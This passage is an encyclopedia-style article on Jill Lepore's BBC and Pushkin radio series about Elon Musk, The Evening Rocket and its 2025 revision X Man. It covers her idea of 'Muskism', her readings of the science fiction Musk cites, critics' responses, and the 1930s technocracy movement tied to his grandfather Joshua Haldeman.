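# Jill Lepore's The Evening Rocket: Elon Musk, Science Fiction and Technocracy

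## The series and its versions, 2021 to 2025

*The Evening Rocket* is a radio series about Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and the science fiction he grew up on. The American historian Jill Lepore made it for BBC Radio 4 in 2021, then revised and expanded it in 2025 as *X Man: The Elon Musk Origin Story*. She argues that Musk took his vision of the future from old stories, some written a century ago, and that he read them as plans although their authors often meant them as warnings.

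Musk grew up in Pretoria under apartheid and left South Africa at 17. He made a fortune when eBay bought the payments company PayPal, and used it to start SpaceX. He has since expanded into electric cars, brain implants and artificial intelligence. He bought the social network Twitter in 2022 and later renamed it X. In 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort.

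Lepore is a professor of American history at Harvard, where she also teaches law, and a staff writer at *The New Yorker*. She has long written about how technological and political change affect each other. In the interview that became Next Big Idea Club's *What Elon Musk Is Getting Wrong About the Future*, she recalled that her history of the United States treats the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as the point where technology advanced beyond people's ability to judge it morally. In her later book on the present-day "artificial state", according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, she argues that a handful of billionaires, including Musk, steer a political order that appears to be run by machines.

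Lepore was drawn to Musk by a historian's question, where his sense of destiny came from, rather than by his personality. In the Next Big Idea interview, Rufus Griscom suggested to her that biographies of the rich and famous bore her and that she had taken no particular interest in Musk before this project. She replied that he was hard to reckon with as a person because the character he plays online is such a caricature.

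### Broadcasts and episodes

Radio 4 broadcast the first episode on Monday 28 June 2021, and The Herald reviewed it in a radio column. The series had five episodes of about half an hour each: "Dimension X", "Planet B", "Iron Man", "Baby X" and "Robin Hood".

Pushkin Industries, the podcast company behind Lepore's history programme *The Last Archive*, released the series in the United States that autumn. The trailer, Pushkin Industries' *The Last Archive Presents* (2021), announced it on 20 October as the show's first US release. The episode list for Pushkin Industries and BBC Radio 4's *Elon Musk* (2021) shows one episode every Monday from 1 to 29 November. Radio 4 repeated the series in April 2022, while Musk was bidding for Twitter.

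The revision followed Musk's move into government. The BBC opened its podcast feed for *X Man* on 4 February 2025. BBC Radio 4's *X Man* (2025) describes an update of the old series with three new episodes, made because both Musk and his origin story kept changing. Pushkin released all eight episodes, two a day, from 27 to 30 March (Pushkin Industries and BBC Radio 4's *X Man*, 2025). The "2023" in the copyright line of Pushkin's feed is misleading, since the episodes came out in 2021 and 2025.

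| *X Man* (2025) | In *The Evening Rocket* (2021) | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The Dark Knight | New | Batman and fascism |
| 2. Dimension X | Episode 1 | Musk's childhood and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* |
| 3. Planet B | Episode 2 | Mars |
| 4. Iron Man | Episode 3 | Tesla and the superhero businessman |
| 5. The Dogefather | Episode 5, as "Robin Hood" | Cryptocurrency |
| 6. Baby X | Episode 4 | Science fiction by and about women |
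| 7. Body Snatchers | New | The "woke mind virus" |
| 8. The Terminator | New | Robot rebellions and the fear of AI |

"The Dogefather" counts as a renamed episode because it and "Robin Hood" are both about the joke cryptocurrency Dogecoin, and because it would otherwise be a fourth new episode, when the BBC gives the number as three.

Lepore also updated the four episodes that kept their titles. In 2021 "Planet B" traced Silicon Valley's fascination with the end of the world, which she calls existential catastrophism. By 2025 she was setting the same history against President Trump's talk of Mars and his dismantling of aid programmes. She had begun the first series by remarking that the usual account of Musk's life makes him sound like a comic-book superhero, and in the 2025 version she added that lately he sounded more like a supervillain.

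Two of the new episodes cover party politics and family history. For "Body Snatchers", Lepore drew on the writings of Musk's grandfather Joshua Haldeman, a leader of the 1930s technocracy movement, which wanted engineers to govern in place of elected politicians. The original series relied mainly on published fiction and Musk's own remarks about it. Connecting Haldeman's pamphlets to Musk requires a different argument.

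### What Lepore means by Muskism

Lepore calls her subject "Muskism". Pushkin's 2021 summary of the series defined it as an extravagant, extreme capitalism in which "stock prices are driven by earnings, and also by fantasies". Lepore adds "existential", for the talk of saving humanity from extinction, and "extraterrestrial", for the rockets. The repeated "ex" is a joke about Musk's favourite letter, X, which appears in the names of his companies and of his son X Æ A-12.

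She gave a stronger version in a *New York Times* essay of 4 November 2021, which the Deccan Herald reprinted. There she claimed that science-fiction fantasies move share prices more than earnings do. This goes much further than the milder definition, which would fit a great many young companies because every share price contains a guess about the future. The claim that fantasy outweighs earnings is about proportions, and the essay has no figures to support it. The essay does give a fuller picture of the culture, describing start-ups that announced ever grander missions in the 1990s as the gap between rich and poor widened, and companies that worry in public about "existential risks" as if only billionaires could rescue everyone else. Lepore also counts Jeff Bezos's space company and Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse, a virtual world entered through a headset, as examples of Muskism.

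Lepore gave her most explicit definition of extreme capitalism the following April, in an NPR interview that appears as Connecticut Public's *A look at Elon Musk and what he represents* (2022). In practice, she said, it is unchecked capitalism based on the view that government has no business regulating economic activity. Culturally, it promotes a vision of the future that serves to bring back economic conditions from the distant past. As an example, she said that H. G. Wells and others wrote about space colonies to condemn British imperialism, and that Musk revives those stories to justify colonizing.

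By 2025 the BBC was describing Muskism as "his brand of extreme capitalism and techno-futurism". The definition now included an outlook and no longer mentioned share prices. It also attributed the extreme capitalism to Musk, whereas the 2021 description of the first episode had attributed it to Silicon Valley and presented Musk as the person who best embodied it. Lepore kept the wider sense. In *The Failed Ideas That Drive Elon Musk*, Lepore (2025) calls his outdated futurism the reigning ideology of Silicon Valley and predicts that it will outlast his time in Washington.

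Lepore's 2022 definition describes, in part, a capitalism that wants government out of the way. That part has aged badly, because Musk spent the early months of 2025 working inside the government. Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff use the word "Muskism" for a theory of their own, in a book of that title. The introduction to their conversation with the podcast host Jon Bateman, *Elon Musk Is Reinventing Capitalism* (Bateman, Tarnoff and Slobodian, 2026), summarizes the book's thesis as a new form of capitalism that fuses technology with political power. On this point, their version fits the Musk of 2025 better than Lepore's does.

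Her other key term is "technocracy", the name of a historical movement from which, she says, much of Muskism descends. Lepore uses "extreme" to describe capitalism, so the phrase "extreme technocracy" would confuse the two terms. They are also in tension, because by her own account in the 2021 essay, the technocrats distrusted capitalism and currency as much as they distrusted democracy. If Muskism is both an extreme capitalism and a descendant of technocracy, then it has inherited the movement's faith in engineers but not its economics.

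### How she reads Musk through his books

In Michigan Public's *How a love of sci-fi drives Elon Musk* (2022), Lepore says that Musk's politics are elusive and that the best way to find them is to look at what he says about science fiction. She therefore takes a story Musk has praised, works out what it meant in its original time and place, and compares that meaning with how Musk uses the story.

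Lepore's main case is *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's space comedy. Musk treats it almost as a bible and plans to name the first SpaceX ship to Mars after the story's spaceship, the Heart of Gold. Adams wrote it for Radio 4 in 1977, the year after South African police fired on thousands of Black schoolchildren in Soweto, and stations around the world, including in Pretoria, broadcast it from 1978. One early episode describes merchants so rich that no planet they settle quite suits them, because the sea is the wrong shade of pink or the day is half an hour too long. An industry grows up on the planet Magrathea to build them custom luxury worlds. Lepore also found that Adams's typewriter carried a sticker reading "END APARTHEID". She asks how anyone could base a vision of the future on a satire of that vision.

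The economic half of this reading is hard to dispute, since the script contains jokes about the rich. Her further claim, that Adams was indicting apartheid in particular, is less well supported, because a sticker is good evidence of his views on South Africa but much weaker evidence of what Magrathea stands for.

It is even harder to tell whether Musk misread the book, because he could quote the same lines whether he missed the satire as a boy or understood it and liked the spaceships anyway. The lesson he says he took from it comes from another joke, in which a giant computer works for millions of years on the question of life, the universe and everything and answers "forty-two". Musk concluded that the hard part is phrasing the question properly. That is a fair reading of the scene, and Lepore objects only that the book has other lessons. She also considers whether the billionaires' love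 of science fiction is just public relations, but sets that possibility aside because they are very smart people who seem to her to have actually read the books.

The method works better where Musk has made a political claim. He once called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks, the Scottish author of the Culture novels. Banks was a socialist, and in a 2010 interview he wondered how readers who took his books for free-market libertarianism had missed the absence of money and private property in them. He had already explicitly rejected the reading that Lepore objects to.

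In the final episode of *X Man*, Lepore extends her conclusion to every piece of Muskism, saying that each began as a future that science fiction foretold "as a cautionary tale". A single counterexample would refute this, and Land Survival's *Come for Elon Musk, best not miss* had already offered one in response to the 2021 series. It is the most detailed hostile review, written by a science-fiction fan who also dislikes Musk. Its example is *Foundation*, Isaac Asimov's saga of a falling galactic empire, which Musk loves so much that a copy went into space on a disk in the car he launched. Lepore takes his devotion as a sign that he wants colonies run by elite white men. The reviewer reads the books as the story of a small, pro-science counterculture that outlasts a superstitious empire, not as a warning against that counterculture. The reviewer adds that *Hitchhiker's* has almost as few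 women as *Foundation* but isn't criticized for it, and that Lepore leaves out Zaphod Beeblebrox, the show-off galactic president whom Adams portrays with obvious affection and who resembles Musk fairly closely.

### Reception

Most reviewers liked the idea of explaining Musk through his reading but disagreed about how much it explained. The Herald's critic wrote of Musk's "possible misreading" of Adams, quoted a line about a galaxy in which no one was poor, "at least no one worth speaking of", and remarked drily that one could take it at face value by trying hard enough. A favourable piece on TechCentral, a South African technology site, focused on Lepore's view that Tesla's investors buy a narrative when they buy the shares. In *What Elon Musk's love of science fiction reveals about Tesla and SpaceX*, written for the technology magazine *Inverse*, Brown stressed the irony that the people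 who inspired Musk might not approve of what he does with their ideas.

The hostile reviewer in Land Survival has a larger complaint than the one about *Foundation*. The reviewer agrees that a new kind of capitalism has taken hold at Amazon, Apple, Google and SpaceX, and credits Lepore with noticing it, but argues that naming it after one man turns a systemic problem into a grievance, flatters Musk, and takes up five half-hours that should have been spent on the system. The reviewer would have called it "X capitalism". Some of the criticism also seemed to the reviewer to leave Musk no way to avoid blame, since Lepore faults Tesla for accepting Bitcoin, whose mining harms the environment, and then faults Musk for changing his mind. The reviewer finished the series more sympathetic to Musk than before.

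Lepore partly conceded the point about the name in April 2022, when she told NPR that "X capitalism" would fit too. But the revised series then had Musk's name in its subtitle and an origin story as its frame. That focus is easier to defend in 2025 than it would have been in 2021, because the private reading of a man who can shut down parts of a government is of public interest in a way that a carmaker's is not.

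Listeners were less enthusiastic than most critics. On Apple Podcasts, Pushkin Industries and BBC Radio 4's *Elon Musk* has 3.9 stars out of five from 119 ratings. One listener found the links to science fiction tenuous but liked the series overall. Another thought it passed off opinion as history, and a third, who had heard only a radio interview about it, thought Lepore personally loathed Musk. Her comments to NPR suggest otherwise. She called Musk extremely smart and often funny, and credited Tesla with driving the shift to electric cars.

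Musk's $43 billion bid for Twitter in April 2022 renewed interest in the series. That month, NPR introduced Lepore as the person to explain him and called her podcast new, although it was almost a year old. Great Pods' *Elon Musk The Evening Rocket Podcast taking off*, a notice on a site that collects podcast reviews, attributed the renewed interest to the buyout. The bid also gave Lepore a new example. Musk said he needed Twitter to save civilization, which, she observed, is what the heroes of science fiction always want to do. She saw little evidence that a healthy democratic society was a priority of his.

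The science-fiction press, at least, received *X Man* more warmly. Martin Jameson gave the first two episodes nine out of ten in *Sci-Fi Bulletin*. He had expected another tedious podcast about Trump and Musk but found a fresh perspective, even on the link between Adams and apartheid-era Pretoria. He thought that link unlikely at first but then found it well argued.

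## Mars, money and superheroes: the argument from science fiction

Lepore accuses other technology billionaires, as well as Musk, of taking warnings for plans. She told Next Big Idea Club that they treat social criticism as a user's manual. Her November 2021 *New York Times* essay, *Elon Musk Is Building a Sci-Fi World, and the Rest of Us Are Trapped in It*, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, opens at Bill Gates's 66th birthday party on the Turkish coast, where a private helicopter ferried guests from a yacht to the beach. The next day Zuckerberg announced his metaverse, in which anyone with a headset could pretend to attend such a party. Lepore writes that boys who once read about invented worlds are now rich enough to build them.

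Lepore's argument from science fiction works only if the books are warnings and have also shaped what Musk does. The evidence varies a good deal from story to story.

### *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*

Adams sets the story of Magrathea and its custom planets in an old galactic empire where life was "wild, rich and, on the whole, tax-free". The business ended when Magrathea grew so rich that the rest of the galaxy sank into poverty. The empire collapsed, and the planet-builders put themselves to sleep until customers could afford them again. In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public, Lepore called the story "an indictment of luxury capitalism". The ending supports that reading even better than the lines she quotes, because the luxury trade destroys the economy that paid for it.

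Musk takes his lesson from another part of the same plot, which Lepore gets slightly wrong. She writes that the people of Magrathea build the computer that answers "forty-two", but in Adams's story a different species builds it. When they complain about the answer, the computer tells them that they never knew what the question was, and it designs a bigger machine to find out. That machine is the Earth, which they order from Magrathea. Musk's lesson, that the hard part is phrasing the question, follows the scene but turns a joke into advice. The Earth works on finding the question for ten million years, and a demolition crew blows it up five minutes before it finishes.

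Lepore says Musk missed the moral of Magrathea, that wealthy colonists should not build luxury colonies on other planets. The comparison with Mars is loose. Adams's merchants want a nicer climate, whereas Mars has a worse climate than Earth, and Musk presents it as insurance against disaster on Earth. The satire fits space tourism much better. Griscom brought up the $55 million price of a seat on an upcoming SpaceX flight, and offered the defence he thought Musk would make, that Tesla also began with an expensive sports car before selling cheaper models.

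To support the link to apartheid, Lepore adds in the essay that South Africa in the 1960s advertised itself to immigrants as a sunny, lavish paradise for whites only, which does resemble Magrathea's pitch to its customers. But when Adams was writing, Britain's top rate of tax on earnings was 83 per cent, and some of the rich moved abroad to avoid it. His joke about a tax-free empire probably reminded his first listeners of them. The reviewer in Land Survival thinks Lepore strains to connect apartheid with space exploration at all. Lepore does not accuse Musk of supporting the regime, and calls him a child of apartheid, not an author of it.

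### Wells and the Martians

Lepore puts Adams in a tradition that goes back to H. G. Wells. Science fiction emerged in an age of empire, and she reads its early voyages to other worlds as stories about the British Empire. Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate who extended British rule in southern Africa, said he would annex the planets if he could. Wells began *The War of the Worlds* (1898), in which Martians invade Earth, by reminding readers that European settlers had wiped out the Tasmanians in fifty years. He asked whether such people could complain if Martians did the same.

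She is right about that novel. But Wells was condemning the seizure of land from the people who lived on it, and Mars has no known inhabitants. Wells also wrote the screenplay for *Things to Come* (1936), in which airmen and engineers rebuild a ruined world and then fire a young couple around the Moon, over the protests of a mob. At the end, the hero declares that humanity must choose between the whole universe and nothing. Wells meant this as inspiration, and it is very close to how Musk talks about Mars. Lepore doesn't quote Musk on Wells in the essay or the NPR interview, so this part of her case is more about the history of the genre than about Musk's reading.

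### "Planet B" and existential catastrophism

Even if Mars has no natives to wrong, settling it might harm people on Earth, which is the subject of BBC Radio 4's *Planet B* (2021). After starting SpaceX, Musk began to speak of making humanity "a multi-planetary species" and of gathering resources to spread consciousness to the stars. According to the notes for *Planet B*, religion and philosophy used to deal with the future of humanity, but under Muskism engineers and entrepreneurs do. The existential catastrophism that goes with this uses the threat of extinction to justify a present project, since almost any sacrifice looks small compared with extinction.

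Lepore's main objection is political. In the 1960s the US government paid for the Moon programme, so taxpayers could and did argue about it. Civil rights activists marched at the Kennedy Space Center the day before the Apollo launch in 1969, and Gil Scott-Heron wrote "Whitey on the Moon". Lepore told Griscom that nobody can object in this way when someone pays from a private fortune, least of all someone who says he need not pay taxes because he is carrying consciousness to the stars. This is a good point about Musk's personal spending but a weaker one about SpaceX, which has depended on public money since at least 2008, when NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract to supply the space station. Congress can refuse to fund such contracts.

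The Land Survival reviewer complains instead that Lepore treats going to space as bad in itself and as a Republican cause. The reviewer agrees that Mars is a dead end for settlement, but would celebrate SpaceX and Bezos's Blue Origin while taxing their owners more. Mining asteroids, for instance, might move some of the dirtiest industry off the Earth.

Griscom pressed the best argument for Musk, that the dangers may be real and preparing for them is rational. Lepore conceded "some portion of that" but not much. She distrusts engineering a way out of problems that engineers created, and she gave nuclear weapons as her example. Significant disarmament took decades of protest, research on radiation, and negotiation, rather than a new gadget. She would rather people stopped developing the threats. Her example answers Musk's preference for technical fixes, but it does not show that fear of extinction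 is a distraction, because her own list of what helped includes Carl Sagan's work on nuclear winter, in which he warned that a war might destroy civilization or even the species.

In 2025 Lepore took the argument further on *The New Yorker*'s radio programme, telling the magazine's editor, David Remnick, that counting billions of future people is the arithmetic behind DOGE. Suppose that 100 billion people will be born if humanity survives, and that a project cuts the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand. On average the project saves ten million lives. Anyone who counts future people equally would then rank it above an aid programme that saves a million people now, and with a large enough guess about the future population, would rank it above any present need.

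The updated "Planet B" offers as evidence Trump's talk of Mars alongside his aid cuts, which shows only that the two happened together. To show that arithmetic about future people lay behind the cuts, we would need evidence that Musk or his staff used it to choose them. There is some evidence that Musk accepts the reasoning in general. In 2022 he recommended *What We Owe the Future*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill argues that future people matter greatly, as a close match for his own philosophy. But Musk's stated complaints were about the government of the day. He defended DOGE by talking about waste, fraud and the national debt, and he called the US aid agency a criminal organization. The arithmetic would also support the cuts only if the savings went towards preventing extinction, and the aid budget was already paying to stop epidemics. Musk admitted that DOGE had briefly cancelled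 Ebola prevention by accident. The link is possible, but the simpler explanation is that he disliked the agency.

### Iron Man

Tesla launched its first car, the Roadster, in 2008, the year the film *Iron Man* came out. The film's hero, Tony Stark, is a billionaire arms dealer who thinks that technology and private enterprise can achieve anything. According to the notes for The Evening Rocket's episode *Iron Man*, the film's creators turned to Musk for help shaping the character. Magazines then put Musk on their covers as the real Tony Stark, and he appeared as himself in *Iron Man 2*.

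Iron Man doesn't fit Lepore's claim that every piece of Muskism began as a cautionary tale. Musk cannot have misread the film as a boy, because its makers partly modelled Tony Stark on him. The film also isn't much of a warning. Stark gives up selling weapons once he sees what they do, but he then saves the day with a better machine of his own, so a viewer who concludes that a brilliant rich man can rescue everybody has understood the plot correctly.

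Lepore's claim that stories make money fits Musk very well. She told NPR that he is the best there is at presenting a product as a way to save humanity. Land Survival's reviewer recalls that Musk helped Tesla survive the financial crisis by persuading customers to preorder the Model S before its design was final. Those customers paid deposits on a car that did not yet exist. Their deposits are easier to interpret than a share price, which reflects both belief in the story and ordinary guesses about profit. The same reviewer is unimpressed by the comparison with Stark, seeing little resemblance beyond Musk's occasional leather jacket.

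Lepore described Musk to Griscom as "a kind of Marvel character in real life", but in *X Man* she later explained, in what Jameson calls wry observations, why he belongs in the rival DC universe with Batman. Jameson also highlights the resemblance between some Teslas and the Batmobile. These comparisons fit Musk's public image closely but are less useful for understanding where his ideas come from.

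### Robin Hood and the Dogefather

The episode on money starts with the share craze of early 2021. Small investors bought stock in GameStop, a struggling chain of video-game shops, and AMC, a cinema chain, partly to hurt the hedge funds that had bet against them. The investors called themselves "apes" and believed their campaign advanced equality. Supporters of cryptocurrency similarly promised that it would free people from banks and governments. *How Science Fiction and Midcentury Angst Shaped Elon Musk* (2021), a favourable review that draws on an interview with Lepore, points out that many of the traders lost money and that cryptocurrencies made many wealthy people richer.

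All money depends on shared belief, since people accept a banknote because they expect others to accept it. But currencies differ in whom people have to trust. Dollar users rely on a central bank and the courts. Two programmers created Dogecoin in 2013 as a joke based on a picture of a dog, and its users relied on a crowd of enthusiasts and, for a time, on Musk, whose posts could move the price. Lepore compares this attitude to that of the Middle Ages, when the wealthiest held power and people trusted individuals rather than institutions. On that view, the attitude behind the futurism is very old, and the GameStop campaign was something like a peasants' revolt.

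The comparison suits Dogecoin better than Bitcoin. Bitcoin's designer wanted a currency that required no trust in any individual, so a network of computers checks every payment. Land Survival's reviewer even cites a science fiction novelist, Kim Stanley Robinson, for the idea that this technology could help save the planet with the right incentives.

This episode also involves no misread book. Robin Hood is a folk hero, and Lepore uses the legend to describe how the traders see themselves. The episode gives her good material on how fantasy moves prices, but hardly any on what Musk learned from reading. The nearest thing to a literary contradiction is that Musk, a self-declared follower of Iain Banks, promotes a currency at all, since Banks's fictional society, the Culture, has no money.

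### The books left out

Lepore attributes the misreading to how narrowly these men read. In "Baby X" she turns to the New Wave, the experimental movement of the 1960s and 1970s, and to feminist and postcolonial writing. The Last Archive's notes for the episode contrast this work with the science fiction that Musk, Bezos and the investor Peter Thiel adore, which is often about immensely rich and powerful men colonizing planets. The episode's title comes from a 1970s story by Lois Gould about a child called X, whose parents keep its sex secret so that nobody can tell it how to behave. Musk also has a son called X, which sharpens the contrast but isn't evidence that he knew the story.

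Ursula K. Le Guin states the criticism best. Her 1976 essay "Science Fiction and Mrs. Brown" takes from Virginia Woolf the figure of Mrs. Brown, an ordinary, flawed woman who is the real subject of every novel. Le Guin worried that midcentury science fiction had built gleaming ships with room for captains, ray guns and loads of colonists, but not for Mrs. Brown. Lepore says the same of the future that the billionaires are planning. Her complaint is about whom the plans are for, so one can accept it without believing that the billionaires have misread science fiction.

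A narrow science fiction canon does not explain Musk well, because the writers he is supposed to have misread are not part of it. Banks was a socialist, and Adams was a satirist of the 1970s. *Tech Bros Stuck in Sci-Fi Childhood*, a post on the blog Better Living Through Beowulf, criticizes the genre's golden age as too male and too technocratic, and lists Adams alongside Le Guin as an alternative to it. If reading Adams and Banks did not change Musk, it is hard to see why reading Octavia Butler would have.

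Lepore has also made this claim more absolute. In 2021 she wrote that the billionaires "seem, mostly, to ignore" such fiction. By August 2026, in Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she said that none of them ever read it, and that they want "libertarian people from the 1950s" such as Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov. She acknowledged that the two differ, and the difference is large. Heinlein is a favourite of libertarians for good reason, but Asimov was a lifelong liberal Democrat.

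### Misreading, or choosing

Lepore has not settled on one account of what went wrong between Musk and the science fiction he read. In her *Times* essay, she says he misread it. According to the 2021 review based on her interview, the young Musk found the dystopian future exciting, which would mean he saw the danger and liked it. And she told NPR that he seems almost to delight in getting a credulous audience to believe he wants to do good, which sounds like deliberate salesmanship. Evidence for one account often counts against the others.

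The general charge has caught on. Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction...* also criticizes people who treat dystopian novels as instruction manuals, and Gal Beckerman built on Lepore's version in *The Atlantic* in 2026. But a writer in UntoldMag offers an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone misreading the books, because the ideas it describes really are in them. On this account, Silicon Valley selectively embraces the most elitist parts of the genre, such as Asimov's psychohistorians, who use mathematics to predict the course of civilization and secretly steer it.

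The optimistic works that Musk cites fit this better than they fit Lepore's pattern. He has said that *Foundation* taught him to try to prolong civilization and to shorten any dark age that follows. Asimov's hero sets out to do the same, and the books present him as right. Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026) recounts that in January 2026 Musk told the US Secretary of War and Pentagon leaders at SpaceX's Texas base, "We want to make Star Trek real". *Star Trek* is a hopeful vision of the future, not a warning. Musk offered the military its big spaceships but left out its politics. Its heroes come from an Earth that has ended poverty and, in the later series, given up money.

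Banks himself rejected the free-market reading of his Culture novels, so he is probably Lepore's safest example. But Boucher and McAvan, of Deakin University in Australia, argue that the novels lend support to authoritarian politics through Special Circumstances, a dirty-tricks team run by superintelligent machines that does evil to bring about good. On this reading, a billionaire who thinks clever people may break the rules for everyone's benefit has found an idea that Banks put in the books. Banks does dwell on the harm these operations do to the people who carry them out, so he hardly recommends them without reservation. Still, Musk could be right that the Culture's benevolent machines answer to nobody, even if he is wrong about its economics.

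"Selective" therefore describes most of Musk's reading of science fiction better than "misread" does. It is also less flattering, because it means he chose to take the rockets and leave the equality.

### Influence or decoration

Much of the visible evidence consists of names. Musk has promised a Mars ship called Heart of Gold, and SpaceX lands its boosters on floating platforms named after Banks's starships, such as *Just Read the Instructions*, though the names don't affect how the platforms work.

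Stories about his boyhood are not much more reliable. Lepore remarks in The Evening Rocket's *Dimension X* that people usually tell his childhood as if it were science fiction, and she plays a clip of his father recalling that the very small Elon would ask, "where is the whole world?" Such stories were told after he became famous, when his family and the press had reason to look for signs of destiny.

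The timing of Musk's interest in Mars helps a little more. In 2001, before SpaceX existed, he was already trying to buy a rocket to land a small greenhouse on Mars, so he wanted to go there before he had anything to gain from saying so. One would suspect marketing if the idea had come only after he had rockets to sell, and Land Survival's reviewer does say that Musk found vague plans for colonies good for SpaceX's publicity. But the timing doesn't show that novels gave him the wish. Lepore herself compares him with Gates, who also read a great deal of science fiction as a boy and made an enormous fortune in technology, but says, "I'm not a Mars person", so the books cannot have been enough on their own.

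The evidence that science fiction influenced Musk is strongest for *Foundation*. The lesson he says he took from it matches a plan he has spent money on, a second home for civilization in case the first one fails. The evidence is weaker for *Hitchhiker's*, because the lesson he reports would suit any engineer.

In Vox's *Jill Lepore on Elon Musk's imaginary world* (2022), Lepore told Sean Illing that Musk is not much of a futurist. The references for that conversation include Robinson's Mars trilogy, which complicates her view of colonies. Robinson's settlers fight the corporations that sent them and argue over whether to alter the planet, but they still build a new society there, so a person can want a Mars colony and share most of Lepore's politics.

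### One man or a system

Land Survival's reviewer mainly objects that "Muskism" attributes a whole economic system to one person. The reviewer also expected Musk's fans to embrace the name, just as the Reagan administration happily adopted "Star Wars", Senator Edward Kennedy's insulting name for its missile-defence plan. Musk himself, the reviewer thought, would enjoy seeing his name on a form of capitalism, however critical the theory.

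Lepore in effect replied to Griscom that her subject was never only Musk. She pointed to Bezos, and to Zuckerberg, who says that Neal Stephenson's fiction inspired his metaverse, although Stephenson's version is a dystopia. These examples don't meet the objection, because three rich readers are still individuals. Slobodian and Tarnoff defend the focus on Musk better on the radio show This Is Hell!, where they call his career a powerful teaching tool because it passes through the main turning points of global capitalism over the last 40 to 50 years. That defence works for a history of contracts, subsidies and markets, but less well for a history of reading, because companies have no childhood reading that could explain what they do. For example, no one's favourite novel explains why Apple runs data centres entirely on renewable energy, as the reviewer credits it with doing.

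By 2026 Lepore had moved somewhat closer to the reviewer's view. She told Scientific American that power was passing to a few companies run by people who think no nation-state has authority over them. She was looking for signs that this shift might stop in voters' fights over data centres rather than in better reading.

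## Technocracy, Musk's grandfather and the 2025 New York Times essay

Lepore traces Musk's ideas to a second source, this time a political one, in her essay *The Failed Ideas That Drive Elon Musk*. *The New York Times* published it on 4 April 2025, while Musk was still leading DOGE. The essay compares his work in Washington with the programme of the technocracy movement and with the opinions of his maternal grandfather, Joshua Haldeman, who belonged to the movement.

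### Howard Scott's movement

A Californian engineer coined the word "technocracy" in 1919, but Howard Scott made it famous. Scott moved to Greenwich Village in New York in 1918 and called himself an engineer. Scott's only training was a few years' work for chemical companies, according to *Doctor Strange*, Lorinc's (2025) profile of Haldeman for *Toronto Life*. He befriended the economist Thorstein Veblen, who thought engineers would run industry better than financiers did. In 1932 Scott and several Columbia University engineers set up a Committee on Technocracy to measure how much energy North America used.

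Their findings reached the public in the depths of the Depression. P2P Foundation's *Technocracy* quotes the historian William Akin on why they caught on. The technocrats argued that machines could already make plenty for everyone, but that for-profit firms used them wastefully and put people out of work. They believed that neither business nor elected government could fix this, so engineers would have to. Between November 1932 and March 1933, *The New York Times* published more than 100 stories about the movement.

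The committee broke up in January 1933, and Scott's faction became Technocracy Incorporated. It planned a single state, the technate, stretching from Panama to the North Pole. A cabinet of experts under a "continental director" would replace every parliament, and the borders within the technate would be abolished. According to one technocratic tract, "popular voting can be largely dispensed with". Scott also promised that the technate would take responsibility for the health and well-being of everyone in it, which he said no political government had ever done.

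Lepore says technocracy failed mainly because democracy succeeded. Franklin Roosevelt took office on 4 March 1933 and began the New Deal, and by summer two of the technocrats' magazines had closed. She calls Akin's (1977) *Technocracy and the American dream* the definitive history of the movement, but Akin blames the technocrats for never working out how to reconcile rule by a technological aristocracy with democracy. Lepore treats that as a lesser cause. The timing supports Akin, because the press and the engineering profession turned on Scott after his rambling speech on national radio on 13 January, seven weeks before Roosevelt became president.

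This affects the frame of her essay, in which the United States chose liberal democracy over technocracy in 1932 and Musk is now trying to reverse that choice. The technocrats did not believe in parties and ran no candidate. Voters chose Roosevelt over Herbert Hoover, an engineer by profession.

The movement carried on in a stranger form, with members wearing identical grey suits, driving grey cars in parades and saluting Scott as Chief Engineer. Lepore called it "quasi-fascist" in *The X-Man*, her 2023 *New Yorker* review of Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, a phrase quoted in the newsletter Unpopular Front. The comparison fits the uniforms better than the programme, since the technocrats had little of fascism's nationalism and promised everyone an equal income.

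### Energy in place of money

This equal income was the centre of the plan. The technocrats wanted to abolish what they called the price system, any economy in which people exchange goods for money. In *The Energy Certificate*, a pamphlet for the movement, Fezer (1938) described its replacement in detail.

Engineers would measure all the energy the continent used over 14 or 15 months. They would subtract the energy needed to run and expand industry and to provide public health, local transport and basic housing. Then they would divide the rest equally among everyone over 25, regardless of sex or occupation. Younger people would get an allowance. Goods in the shops would be priced by the energy used to make them. In Fezer's example, a steelworker with 13,090 units buys a pair of size 11 shoes for 23 units and has 13,067 left.

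The certificates would expire, and nobody could save, lend, steal or give them away. A machine would record every purchase, down to the style of a shoe, so that planners would know at once what people wanted. Individuals would own their clothes and personal implements, but not the means of production or even a car. They would pay for transport by time and distance.

Fezer admitted that the system would not work where goods were scarce. Another flaw was that he left human effort out of the calculation because it came to less than 2 per cent of the energy used. A violin that took a craftsman months to make would therefore cost almost nothing, and its price would not limit how many people asked for one.

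Lepore writes that people in the technate would have numbers instead of names, and mentions a technocrat who went by 1x1809x56. In the pamphlet, Fezer does assign everyone a registration number at birth, but he leaves a space on each certificate for the holder's signature, so on paper, at least, the number was closer to a Social Security number than to a new name.

### From Saskatchewan to Pretoria

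Haldeman, a chiropractor who also farmed in Saskatchewan, lost his farm to the banks in the Depression. He joined the Co-operative Commonwealth Federation, Canada's democratic socialist party, and chaired one of its constituency associations in 1934. Two years later he left for Technocracy Incorporated. Lepore calls him its leader in Canada, but the posts Lorinc lists, research director for Saskatchewan and "authorized instructor", were more modest.

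Canada banned the organization on 20 June 1940 as subversive. Haldeman took out a newspaper advertisement defending it. The police arrested him in Vancouver that October, and a court in Regina fined him. He quit in 1941, after Hitler invaded the Soviet Union and Scott's headquarters declared support for the Soviets.

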